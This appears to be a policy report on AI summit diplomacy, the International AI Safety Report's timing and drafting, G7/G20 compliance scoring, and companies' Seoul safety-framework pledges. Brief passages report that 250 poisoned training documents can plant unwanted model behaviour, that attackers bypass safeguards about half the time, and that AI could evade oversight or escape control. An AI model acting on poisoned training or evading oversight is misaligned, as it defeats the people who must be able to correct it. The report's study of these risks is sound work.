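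Trump received Chinese president Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September. He had written beforehand that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents*. The two governments nevertheless agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and planned a bilateral channel for reporting incidents. Their statements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, and both mention a further exchange by or in November. The main difference is that the American statement uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese one uses "AI".

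The channel existed mainly on paper. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the White House announcement didn't make clear when the channel would open or which incidents it would cover, and that the two sides hadn't specified what information they would share. Setting it up would take work that two presidents can't do in a short meeting. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

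Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, the day after he joined Macron's meeting. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said that the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about a serious incident. Washington was therefore willing to discuss with its main rival some of the subjects covered by the Paris Call, which it had just declined to sign.

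Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His account left the scope unclear, because he first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions and operations, which would exclude much of what armed forces do. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese government promised greater cooperation on AI in its summary of the meeting, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips.

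This was the two presidents' third summit of the year, and they planned to meet again at the G20 in Miami in mid-December. They were meeting more often than governments ever have in the AI summit series, though mostly to discuss trade. Frequent contact helped produce a dialogue, a date for its next exchange and a plan for a channel. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought the September results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on. If he is right, more meetings would add little until the politics changed.

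### What speed gained and what it didn't

| | Call for Control | Paris Call | Bridgetown appeal | US–China arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who backed it first | 20 countries and the European Commission | 6 countries and 10 companies, on the Canadian list | The hosts | 2 countries |
| Most definite task | Explore an international institution | Shutdown mechanisms and a public repository | A risk management framework | Another exchange of views and an incident channel |
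| Deadline | None | None | One year | November 2026, for the exchange only |
| Penalty for failure | None | None | None | None |

The Paris Call specifies who must do what, but sets no deadline. The Bridgetown meeting produced a task and a date, but no government took responsibility for either. Washington and Beijing agreed to hold another conversation by a set date, which was the only outcome to specify who would act, what they would do and by when.

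The text that heads of government and leading developers signed in November 2026 still had much stronger wording on severe risk than the last two summit declarations. It named loss of control, along with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The short lead time is at most part of the explanation. Leaders call urgent meetings when something has frightened them, and frightened leaders would probably have written stronger texts on any schedule. If the Hugging Face break-in had happened a month before the New Delhi summit, that declaration might have mentioned risk too. Macron could also invite people who were likely to agree with him, while India wanted the support of as many countries as possible. Six states signed a detailed text and 90 signed a vague one, but small groups can usually agree on more detail than large ones, whatever the timing.

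The autumn meetings show that governments don't need a long lead time to write specific wording. The French drafters had at most 47 days after the Security Council debate to finish a text with separate duties for governments and developers. When an incident creates demand for an agreement, willing governments could write one within weeks and leave it open for others to join. The next scheduled summit could then work on the details.

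The short notice probably didn't lose the organisers American support. The US government had already rejected the 2025 Paris summit statement despite France's long lead time, and in September 2026 it objected to global control of AI in principle. Another six months of drafting would hardly have changed its position, unless the drafters had removed whatever it disliked.

Haste cannot explain the missing timetables either. A date takes only a few words to write, and American and Chinese officials agreed on one during a state visit. The signatories of the Paris Call could have promised a first version of their public repository by the Geneva summit. They may have avoided setting a date because none of them wanted to be seen missing it.

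Verification takes technical work that leaders can't do in an afternoon. People who know the systems need months to decide what counts as a working shutdown mechanism, how an outsider could test it without learning a company's secrets, and which incidents are serious enough to report. A meeting called at a few weeks' notice can use their answers only if the work has already started.

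## How researchers prepare evidence for a summit date

The International AI Safety Report is the main attempt to have technical answers ready when governments meet. It reviews existing research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can reduce them. Governments commissioned it at Bletchley, and an edition has come out shortly before every summit since. It's much less clear that its findings have changed what governments signed.

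### Three editions and two updates

Rishi Sunak proposed the report a week before Bletchley, and the governments there agreed to it. He took the idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the work. Under the terms in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the writers would summarise existing research, make no policy recommendations, and publish before the next summit. They had 201 days and published four days before the summit.

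| Edition | Published | Evidence up to | Next summit | Days from cut-off to summit | Days from publication to summit | Contributors | Countries on the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 17 May 2024 | Not stated | Seoul | – | 4 | 75 experts | 30 |
| First full report | 29 January 2025 | 5 December 2024 | Paris | 67 | 12 | 96 experts | 30 |
| First key update | 15 October 2025 | Not stated | New Delhi | – | 124 | 18 writers and the chair | 30 |
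| Second key update | 25 November 2025 | Not stated | New Delhi | – | 83 | 13 writers and the chair | 30 |
| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | 30 November 2025 | New Delhi | 78 | 13 | Over 100 experts | 29 |

The publication dates come from the UK government's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* and *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the Australian government's *First key update* (2025), PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) and a press release from the office of the International AI Safety Report (2026). Governments nominate the members of the panel in the last column. The UN and the EU have also had nominees from the start, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, joined them for the first full report.

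The interim report gives no cut-off date, but it cites at least one paper from May 2024, so the writers were still adding sources in the last three weeks before Seoul. In a closing note to *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) wrote that the short time had left many important issues "unaddressed or only covered briefly". He had kept companies out to avoid conflicts of interest and consulted very few civil society groups. By the 2026 edition, 30 civil society groups and 18 companies were reviewing the draft. The extra time mostly allowed for more reviewers, and the report's scope narrowed.

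The writers also seem to have kept to the summit dates more closely than to their own timetable. Britain originally planned to publish the first full report in the last quarter of 2024. It came out four weeks late, but 12 days before the Paris summit.

An official from the US Department of Commerce sat on the panel for the first full report. The second full report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), lists panel members from the other 29 countries but none from the United States. Several American developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, still reviewed the draft.

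No new edition or update seems to have appeared since February 2026. The Australian government's page on the first key update, revised in June 2026, still mentioned only two key updates.

### Who decides the wording

The drafting rules for the interim and first full reports appeared on 1 February 2024, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Together with the account of the review process in the 2026 edition, they give roughly this sequence:

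1. The chair decides the scope and appoints the writers, who draft the chapters.
2. Outside specialists comment on early drafts.
3. The government nominees, a group of senior researchers, companies and civil society groups comment on a combined draft.
4. The writers accept or reject the comments. If the nominees can't agree on a point, the chair decides.
5. The nominees receive a near-final version, and any who still disagree can have their views printed in a footnote or appendix.
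6. The secretariat publishes the report. British officials run it with Mila, the AI institute in Montreal where Bengio works.

The rules require the panel to meet at least twice for each report. Governments can comment on drafts but can't block publication. Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee, found the interim report's tone "excessively negative" and feared that policymakers would conclude the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also thought the report's failure to cover assessments of AI's effects on fundamental rights was a significant omission. Both complaints appear in an appendix, and the report came out on time. If every government had needed to approve the text, Ireland could have held it up four days before the Seoul summit.

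A nominee's comments aren't necessarily a government's position. Many nominees are university researchers, and every edition has a disclaimer that it doesn't represent the views of the governments that supported it.

Governments can still slow the work down by nominating panel members late. On 4 July 2025, less than five months before the cut-off for the second full report, the panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* had "Awaiting nomination" next to Australia's name. The writers had just over a year between the Paris and New Delhi summits, and planning took nearly half of it, from February to July.

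### Why the writers added updates

The first full report was already out of date when it was published. The team finished writing on 5 December 2024, and in the 55 days before publication OpenAI released early test results for a new model, o3. It did much better than earlier models on several of the hardest tests of programming, scientific reasoning and abstract reasoning. In a note at the front of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) wrote that many experts, including him, had until recently thought the result on one of these tests was out of reach. He asked readers to remember while reading the risk chapters that AI had improved since the team wrote them.

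The chair can flag one surprise in a note, but can't revise 200 pages of analysis that way. The team therefore introduced key updates, shorter reports on whatever had changed most. In the foreword to the first key update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explained that AI was moving too fast for a single yearly publication, because significant changes could happen within months and sometimes weeks. They made the same case to a wider audience in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Their example was reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. These were new and of uncertain importance when the first full report came out, and nine months later millions of people used them every day.

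The first update covered capabilities and the risks that follow from them. The second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, covered safeguards. They reported, for example, that skilled attackers with ten attempts could still get past a model's defences about half the time.

The updates were a sensible idea, but their timing was odd. The first came 259 days after the full report it updated, the second 41 days later, and the next full report 70 days after that. A minister who needed current evidence in September 2025 had only the January report, but three new documents were out by the following February. The updates may have been early by-products of writing the next full edition. If the aim is to keep the evidence current between summits, spacing them evenly through the year would work better, particularly when the next summit is sixteen months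 away.

### How fast evidence ages

Suppose a measure of AI capability doubles every d days. Over D days, it doubles D/d times, so it grows by a factor of 2^(D/d).

A common measure is the length of task that AI can complete, counted by how long a person would need for it. In the first key update, Bengio and colleagues reported that the longest software and reasoning tasks that leading systems could finish half the time had gone from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. Taking two hours as the end point, that is growth by a factor of 6.7, or 2.7 doublings. The doubling time is therefore

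d = 365 / log₂(120/18) ≈ 133 days

The second full report gives a later and more cautious figure. Bengio and colleagues estimate that AI agents could "reliably" complete programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Growth from ten minutes to thirty in a year implies a doubling time of about 230 days. Both estimates are rough, and growth may have been faster than they imply, since the first measure ended above two hours and the second started below ten minutes.

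| Period | Days | Growth if d is 133 | Growth if d is 230 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of the first full report to Paris | 67 | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| Bletchley to Seoul | 202 | 2.9 times | 1.8 times |
| New Delhi to Geneva | 490 | 12.8 times | 4.4 times |
| Cut-off of the second full report to Geneva | 568 | 19 times | 5.5 times |

At the faster rate, if a system could manage two-hour tasks at one summit, its successor could manage tasks of almost six hours after 202 days and about 26 hours after 490 days. The longer interval also makes the successor's abilities harder to predict, because the estimates from the two doubling times differ by a factor of about 1.6 after 202 days and 2.9 after 490.

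This supports frequent summits less than it seems to, because negotiators need evidence that is fresh when they meet, and that depends on the time since the cut-off, which was 67 days for Paris and 78 for New Delhi. If researchers write a new edition for each summit, ministers in Geneva could have evidence as fresh as ministers had in New Delhi. Long intervals cause problems when governments act on an old report between summits, or when nobody writes a new one. Without another edition before June 2027, ministers in Geneva would be working from evidence almost nineteen months old.

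The calculation also assumes steady growth and a measure that can keep doubling, which test scores can't do. In *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI*, Phillips (2026) highlights a figure from the UN panel's first report, which found that scores on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, rose from 19% to 88% in a year. At 88%, the test has little left to measure, and researchers need a harder one before they can report further progress.

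Evidence also goes out of date at different rates. The interim report of May 2024 credited AI with solving textbook mathematics problems. Fourteen months later, several models performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Other findings may well stay useful for years, such as the second key update's finding that 250 malicious documents hidden in training data can be enough to plant unwanted behaviour in a model. Reassuring findings usually go out of date first. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control in a way that left people no clear means of regaining it. The Hugging Face break-in that summer doesn't prove the judgment wrong, because it fell well short of permanent loss of control. But the judgment would need checking again before anyone based regulation on it in 2027.

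Including forecasts can partly make up for a report going out of date. The second full report has four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, from stagnation to rapid acceleration. Someone reading it a year later can see which scenario AI progress has been following.

### What reached the summit texts

The report got the most attention at the Seoul summit. Ministers there scheduled its final version for the Paris summit and described severe risks similar to those it covered, including biological weapons and AI that evades oversight. The report had been public for only four days, so any influence on the ministers' wording probably came through the government nominees, who had already commented on drafts. The same ideas were also circulating in ministries and AI safety institutes, so the overlap alone doesn't establish where the ministers' drafters got them.

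The organisers presented the first full report at the Paris summit. France's AI minister, Clara Chappaz, and her British counterpart had signed a joint foreword declaring that there would be "no adoption of this technology without safety". But the governments' statement hardly mentioned severe risks.

The contrast was sharper in New Delhi. Ashwini Vaishnaw, a minister in the Indian government, which hosted the summit, wrote in his foreword to the second full International AI Safety Report that safety and security "remain critical priorities". He singled out the report's material on dangerous capability thresholds. The New Delhi Declaration, published less than three weeks later, doesn't contain the word "safety", so it doesn't mention the report by name.

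Publication dates may be part of the problem. The first full report came out 12 days before Paris opened, when officials from EU governments had already held two of their three recorded meetings on the statement. The second came out 13 days before New Delhi, after the only such meeting on record, and the declaration was nearly finished a week later. A report published two weeks before a summit is useful to journalists and speechwriters but too late for the drafters. Publishing two months earlier would have made the evidence older when the summit opened, by a factor of about 1.4 at the faster growth rate, but that seems worthwhile to reach people while they can still change the text.

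But earlier publication probably wouldn't have been enough, because it can't make a host use evidence on a subject the host has decided to leave out. The two key updates appeared 124 and 83 days before the New Delhi summit, early enough for the drafting, and had no visible effect on the declaration either.

Bengio seems to have expected little from the declaration. Before the New Delhi summit, he said he didn't foresee treaties emerging, but that coordination can be informal and summits help with it (quoted in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*). If he is right, some of the report's influence lies in conversations and national policy, where it's much harder to trace.

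### The UN panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also works to a deadline. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that the panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The preliminary report covers more topics than the safety report, including the economy, human rights, culture and child safety. A fuller report will follow in 2027, according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*.

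Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, so a finding that appears in both isn't quite independently confirmed. The two projects have at least divided the work. The 2026 safety report dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, partly because the UN panel would cover the broader subjects.

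Because the panel must report to every Dialogue, it has a guaranteed audience, an advantage the safety report lacks. Britain has agreed to provide the report's secretariat only until the participating countries find a permanent host for it.

The 2027 calendar could also suit the panel well. The second Dialogue opens on 3 May, 49 days before the Geneva summit. Negotiators have never had that much time with a full edition of the safety report before a summit. If Swiss officials keep part of their text open until May, they could use evidence that every UN member had just received.

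### Speed against approval

Phillips calls the UN panel "an IPCC for AI", and Sunak made a similar comparison for the safety report. The UK government says the report's guiding principles also drew on the IPCC's practice. But the IPCC is far slower, taking five to seven years to complete a full assessment. Scientists write several drafts, experts and governments comment on them, and government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

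The first part of the IPCC's sixth assessment covered papers accepted by 31 January 2021. It came out on 9 August, 190 days later, and the UN climate conference in Glasgow opened 273 days after the cut-off. That is about four times the delay between the first full AI safety report's cut-off and the Paris summit. The delay matters little for climate science, because the warming effect of carbon dioxide doesn't change in nine months. At the faster rate of AI progress, the same delay would turn a two-hour task limit into one of more than eight hours. Over a five-year cycle, the limit would double between 8 and 14 times, and most of the chapter on capabilities would be out of date.

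Having governments approve the text delays IPCC reports, but a government that has approved a sentence finds it awkward to dispute it in negotiations. Approval does not guarantee support, however. In December 2018 the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait opposed wording in which the UN climate conference would have "welcomed" an IPCC report on 1.5 degrees of warming, even though governments had approved the report's summary only two months before.

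Requiring approval would also let reluctant governments weaken or delay the text. Under the current rules, the safety report could go ahead without an American nominee. If every country had to agree on each line of the summary, one determined delegation could have kept loss of control out of it, leaving the evidence out of the report as well as the declaration. A say over the text may give governments more reason to stay involved, but a veto probably would not have kept the United States on the panel, since it left even though it could comment without giving anything up.

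The faster method looks better for facts about capabilities. As far as the public record shows, governments at the AI summits haven't rejected the safety report's findings. They've mostly written declarations on other subjects, and line-by-line approval doesn't change that. Such approval could be worth the time for a few slow-changing matters that governments need to agree on anyway, such as what counts as a serious incident or how to define a risk threshold. Officials could settle a page or two of these definitions over several months, and scientists could keep the measurements up to date without seeking approval.

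## Promises kept: G7 and G20 scores and the AI companies' Paris deadline

Most government promises at AI summits are too vague to check, so the best evidence on whether deadlines and frequent meetings help comes from older forums. Researchers led by John Kirton at the University of Toronto have scored how well members kept their G7 promises every year since 1996 and their G20 promises since 2008. The AI summits have produced one promise that outsiders can check in a similar way. In Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit.

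### How a promise gets a score

The rules are in the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), and the procedure has four steps:

1. Analysts go through the summit's documents and extract every commitment. It must be specific enough to measure, concern future action and use a verb that binds, such as "pledge". "Welcome" and "urge" don't count.
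2. They choose a small set of priority commitments that represents the summit as a whole.
3. For each one, every member gets +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for work in progress and −1 for doing little or nothing. The period runs from the end of one summit to the start of the next.
4. They average the scores and often convert them to percentages with the formula P = 50 × (S + 1).

If seven of nine members comply, one has started and one has done nothing, the average is 0.67, or about 83%. Partly finished work counts as half, which makes the averages look generous. *Raising compliance with G20 commitments* (Kirton and Rapson) reports average compliance of 71%, but *AI for global governance* (Rapson and Kirton, 2024) reports that only 54% of G20 commitments and 62% of G7 commitments were fully met.

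The scorers assess only a small part of what leaders promise. They chose 20 of the 150 commitments from the G7's 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada. They chose 15 of the 223 from the G20's 2022 summit in Bali, according to the Saudi Gazette's *G20 members achieve 79% compliance with 2022 Bali commitments* (2023). They choose mainly by importance, but the manual also lets them consider whether members can act within a year and whether reliable information exists. These additional criteria are practical, but they probably favour promises that are easy to judge.

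A good score doesn't show that the summit changed anything, because the manual doesn't require strict causality and a government may fulfil a promise by chance. Analysts give −1 when they find no evidence of action, but the G20 Research Group warns that this needn't mean unwillingness, since some policies take several summit cycles to carry out.

### Deadlines and long timetables

Kirton and Rapson analysed 5,407 scores for 277 G20 commitments made between 2008 and 2018. Their later study used 7,940 G20 scores and 5,994 G7 scores for summits up to 2021.

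| Feature | G20, first study: change in score | G20, second study: change in chance of complying | G7, second study: change in chance of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific date in the promise | −15.12% | −40% | – |
| Timetable of several years | – | −37% | – |
| Ministers' meeting | +4.4% (same subject) | +55% before the summit, +49% after | +30% before the summit |
| Strongly binding wording | +12.33% | +37% | – |
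| Sum of money in the promise | – | −55% | – |

The second study's percentages probably describe changes in odds, which would explain why they look much larger. The G7 model gives +105% for promises that mention democracy or human rights, and a 62% chance can't more than double. At the G20's average of 54%, the odds of full compliance are about 1.17 to 1. On that reading, promises with a date have odds 40% lower, about 0.70 to 1, which is a 41% chance. The difference is about 13 percentage points, close to the first study's result.

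Kirton and Rapson say that a date makes compliance harder but that leaders may want one anyway, so it would be wrong to conclude that leaders should avoid dates. A government can plainly fail to open a testing institute by June, whereas almost any new measure can satisfy a scorer if the promise was to "strengthen oversight". Under the manual, scorers also give specific elements more weight, which adds to this difference.

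Results from the G7 point the other way. *Explaining Compliance with G8 Financial and Development Commitments* (Kirton, 2006) examined 42 finance-related promises that the G7, called the G8 while Russia was a member, made from 1996 onwards. Compliance was higher when leaders set a specific timetable and gave the promise a prominent place in their declaration. *Making G8 leaders deliver* (Kirton, Roudev and Sunderland, 2007) studied health promises and recommended giving them a one-year deadline. But climate promises with a deadline, short or long, averaged 76% compliance, only slightly above the 74% for all 103 climate promises that the researchers assessed, according to *G7 France*, a volume on the 2026 Évian summit.

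These findings may all be right, because the G7 is smaller than the G20 and its finance ministers meet several times a year. The G20 variable for a "specific date" also treats a deadline three months away the same as one in 2030, so the G20 evidence can't show whether a promise due by the next summit is more likely to be kept than one with no date.

Long timetables have a worse record at the G20. The Global Solutions Initiative's *G20 performance on climate change* calls them a strong inhibitor of compliance, in line with the 37% reduction in the table. Part of this may come from the scoring. Analysts judge a five-year promise after about one year, so they have to decide how much a government should have done by then. One passage in the manual divides the task into equal yearly shares, but another rejects equal shares for multi-year spending in favor of steady percentage growth. If governments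 promise to double a $1 billion fund in six years, the target after one year is $1.17 billion under the first method and $1.12 billion under the second. A government that spent $1.14 billion would miss the first target but exceed the second.

This suggests that governments at AI summits should split long promises into yearly pieces. A government could promise a budget for a testing institute within one year, a director within two and the institute itself within three. Analysts would then have a specific promise to check at each summit.

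### Ministers' meetings and repeated attention

Ministers' meetings have the most consistent positive results, and summit hosts can arrange them. The second study's figures imply that full compliance rises from the G20 average of 54% to about 64% when ministers meet before the summit, and by almost the same amount when they meet afterwards.

That similarity makes the cause harder to identify. A meeting beforehand can improve a promise's wording, and a meeting afterwards can keep officials working on it. But governments also call ministers together on subjects they already care about, and they would probably keep more of those promises anyway.

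Results for single subjects are uneven. G7 climate compliance was 10% higher in years when environment ministers met. *G7 France* reports 100% compliance on energy in years with a meeting of energy ministers or a new official body. It also reports that the best summits for gender equality averaged 90% compliance and coincided with two ministerial meetings, while the worst averaged 61% and had only one. Picking out the best and worst results and then looking for differences between them can easily turn up a coincidence. Foreign ministers gave more attention to the gender equality promises that members kept least.

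Finance ministers of the leading economies had their own forum from 1973, yet finance had some of the lowest scores in the earliest study of G7 promises, which covered 1975 to 1989. Kirton suggests that the forum may have harmed compliance. In his later data, promises scored higher when finance ministers had made essentially the same commitment beforehand or reaffirmed it in the following year. So whether ministers take up the leaders' promises may matter more than whether they meet.

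Leaders can also return to a subject themselves. Rapson and Kirton found that members were more likely to keep G20 promises that referred to other G20 summits. In the first study, promises scored 2.6% higher when there were ten more on the same subject. But the Kananaskis results show little sign that familiarity helps. By the interim count, three ambitious promises on quantum technology, a new subject, averaged 84%, and two on migration, an old one, averaged 85%. Two on wildfires, also largely new, averaged 60%. With two or three promises per subject, these differences mean very little.

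None of this directly tests the effect of how often summits are held. Kirton and Rapson did not include the interval between summits among their eight variables, though they did include the number of words in the summit's documents, which had no significant effect. G20 leaders did meet twice a year in 2009 and 2010, but the financial crisis that prompted those meetings also gave them unusual reasons to act.

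The scoring period also makes it hard to compare intervals, because it lasts from one summit to the next and a longer gap gives governments more time to keep their promises. Average compliance with the Bali promises rose from 75% at the end of April 2023 to 79% in late August. If the AI summits were scored the same way, governments would have had under seven months to keep their Bletchley promises and would have sixteen months to keep those from New Delhi. The extra time alone could make the New Delhi scores higher.

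Urgent meetings can produce promises that members keep. The G20 held an emergency summit on 26 March 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic. Within two months, members' average score for carrying out its 11 priority decisions was 72%, about the same as the usual G20 average after a full year. The AI meetings of autumn 2026 may not do as well, because a pandemic gives governments stronger reasons to follow through than any summit schedule could.

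### How much the scores can explain

Together, the measured features explain very little of the variation in scores. Kirton and Rapson's variables account for about 7% of it at the G20. The later models account for 7.3% at the G7 and 8.3% at the G20, even with economic conditions included. The simpler of the later study's two forecasting models was right 67% of the time on scores it hadn't seen, while predicting that every member would keep every promise would have been right about 62% of the time for the G7.

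The comparison between dated and undated promises also rests on 277 promises, not 5,407 independent cases. Each G20 promise has about 20 scores, one for each member, and they all share the same date or lack of one. The second study isn't independent confirmation, because it includes most of the same summits and comes from the same research group.

In the Toronto data, ambitious promises score higher than unambitious ones, the opposite of what we would expect if governments scored well by promising little, as bargaining theory predicts. At the 1996 summit in Lyon, ambitious promises averaged 78% and unambitious ones 60%. For Kananaskis the manual gives 78% and 35%, but the second figure is misleading because the researchers had halved the scores of unambitious promises to penalise them, and the manual treats the halved scores as actual compliance. Undoing the halving gives about 70%, so the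 gap is about 8 points rather than 43.

Even the corrected figures don't refute the theory, because the measure of ambition depends mostly on the verb. "Promote" counts as ambitious and "remain committed" doesn't, yet a government can promote AI safety by giving a speech. To keep the Seoul promise, the AI companies had to write a document.

### What the companies promised at Seoul

Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. In its framework, each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model.

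The text also lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why. Outsiders had been sceptical about enforcement from the start. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, an Effective Altruism Forum post from May 2024, called the pledge close to the best possible but complained that hardly anyone read existing frameworks or checked whether companies followed them.

Four more companies (Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI) joined just before the deadline. MLex (2025) reported their signatures on 7 February, three days before the Paris summit opened.

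METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, kept a list of the companies that had published frameworks. The dates below come from that list and from a copy of METR's page in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*. The other columns come from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compared the frameworks as they stood in December 2025. An asterisk marks the companies that joined in February 2025.

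| Company | First published | Capability thresholds | Conditions for stopping deployment | Conditions for stopping development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Magic* | 2024 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | 2024 | No | Yes | No |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
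| G42 | 3–8 February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | 3–8 February 2025 | No | No | No |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | About 10 February 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | About 10 February 2025, as a draft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia* | Later in 2025 | No | No | Yes |
| IBM | Only a summary of existing practices | – | – | – |
| Samsung | Only a framework for AI on devices | – | – | – |
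| Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI, MiniMax*, 01.AI* | Nothing by late 2025 | – | – | – |

Some of these dates are estimates. METR's list seems to be in order of publication, which places G42 and Cohere between Meta and Microsoft, and Amazon and xAI just after Microsoft.

Of the 20 eventual signatories, five published a suitable framework before 2025, six in roughly the last week before the deadline, and one later. The other eight had published none by the end of 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight without one, including all three Chinese companies.

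### What the deadline did

The bunching is hard to attribute to chance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed at Seoul, which left 13 of the original signatories without one. Seven of those 13 later published one, six of them in about the last eight of the 265 days available. If the seven had chosen their dates at random, the expected number of frameworks published in those eight days would have been 0.2. This is the deadline effect from the bargaining experiments, except that the companies were carrying out an agreement they had already made.

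The deadline had much less effect once it had passed. Nine signatories still had no suitable framework after the Paris summit, and only one of them, Nvidia, published one by December. The agreement had no penalty for lateness, and a company that missed the deadline had little reason to draw attention to itself by publishing three months late.

MiniMax and 01.AI signed the promise three days before it was due and still hadn't kept it at the end of the year. Perhaps they signed for the publicity, or expected a grace period that the text doesn't mention.

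In January 2025, when almost none of the missing frameworks had appeared, Velasco and colleagues cited the Seoul promise as evidence for holding regular summits. Events over the following weeks partly supported their argument, since the Paris summit, 265 days after Seoul, gave the companies a public deadline they would otherwise have lacked. But a fixed date without a summit might have worked as well.

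Nobody asked a similar set of companies to publish frameworks without a deadline, so we can't know how many would have published anyway. Four of the 12 frameworks appeared before their companies had signed, and Magic published in 2024 without having promised anything. Others had separate reasons to write one. A draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already called for developers to have a safety framework, as *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) pointed out that January. The deadline probably affected when most of the six late companies published, but it is much less certain that it affected whether they did.

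The companies that failed to publish differ from the others in ways that have little to do with timing. The largest American developers all published. IBM and Samsung wrote about AI governance but not about severe risks, perhaps because frontier models are a small part of their business. A promise to stop deployment is harder for Mistral AI to keep because it releases open-weight models, and a company can't recall a model that people have already copied.

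### What the frameworks contained

Publication was the easiest part of the promise to check. The companies also pledged to set thresholds and to be willing to halt both deployment and development. According to METR's comparison, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft cover thresholds and both kinds of halt. These six companies are half of those that published frameworks and fewer than a third of the signatories.

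Haste doesn't seem to have made the frameworks less complete. Three of the five published before 2025 have all the elements, as do three of the six from the last week. The comparison is rough because some companies had revised their texts by December, while most of the late companies had not. Companies may also have worked on the documents for months and held them until the summit.

Having a threshold on paper is also a low standard. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, graded the 16 original signatories nine days after the deadline. Ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise, six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B−, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Meta and xAI had both published something but were still among the ten.

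The companies' score therefore depends heavily on who does the scoring. Ten of the 16 companies (63%) published a framework, but only six (38%) satisfied the Midas Project. On the Toronto scale, the companies would average 50% if those six counted as full compliance, the other four that published as partial, and the remaining six as none. The G7's average across all subjects is 78%. This gap doesn't show that companies are less reliable than governments, because the Seoul promise had a date and a list of required contents, and many G7 promises have neither.

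Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter test in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scoring 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median framework scored about 18%, and a company that combined the best practices of all its competitors would score 54%. The researchers found the commitments too vague for anyone to predict a company's decisions or even determine whether it had kept its word.

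Some of the vagueness comes from exceptions. Meta promised protection against hacking only as far as it was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, the company's adoption of the measures depended partly on whether other developers adopted similar ones. A company might reasonably worry that its competitors will ignore a risk, but the promise at Seoul had no such condition.

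### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

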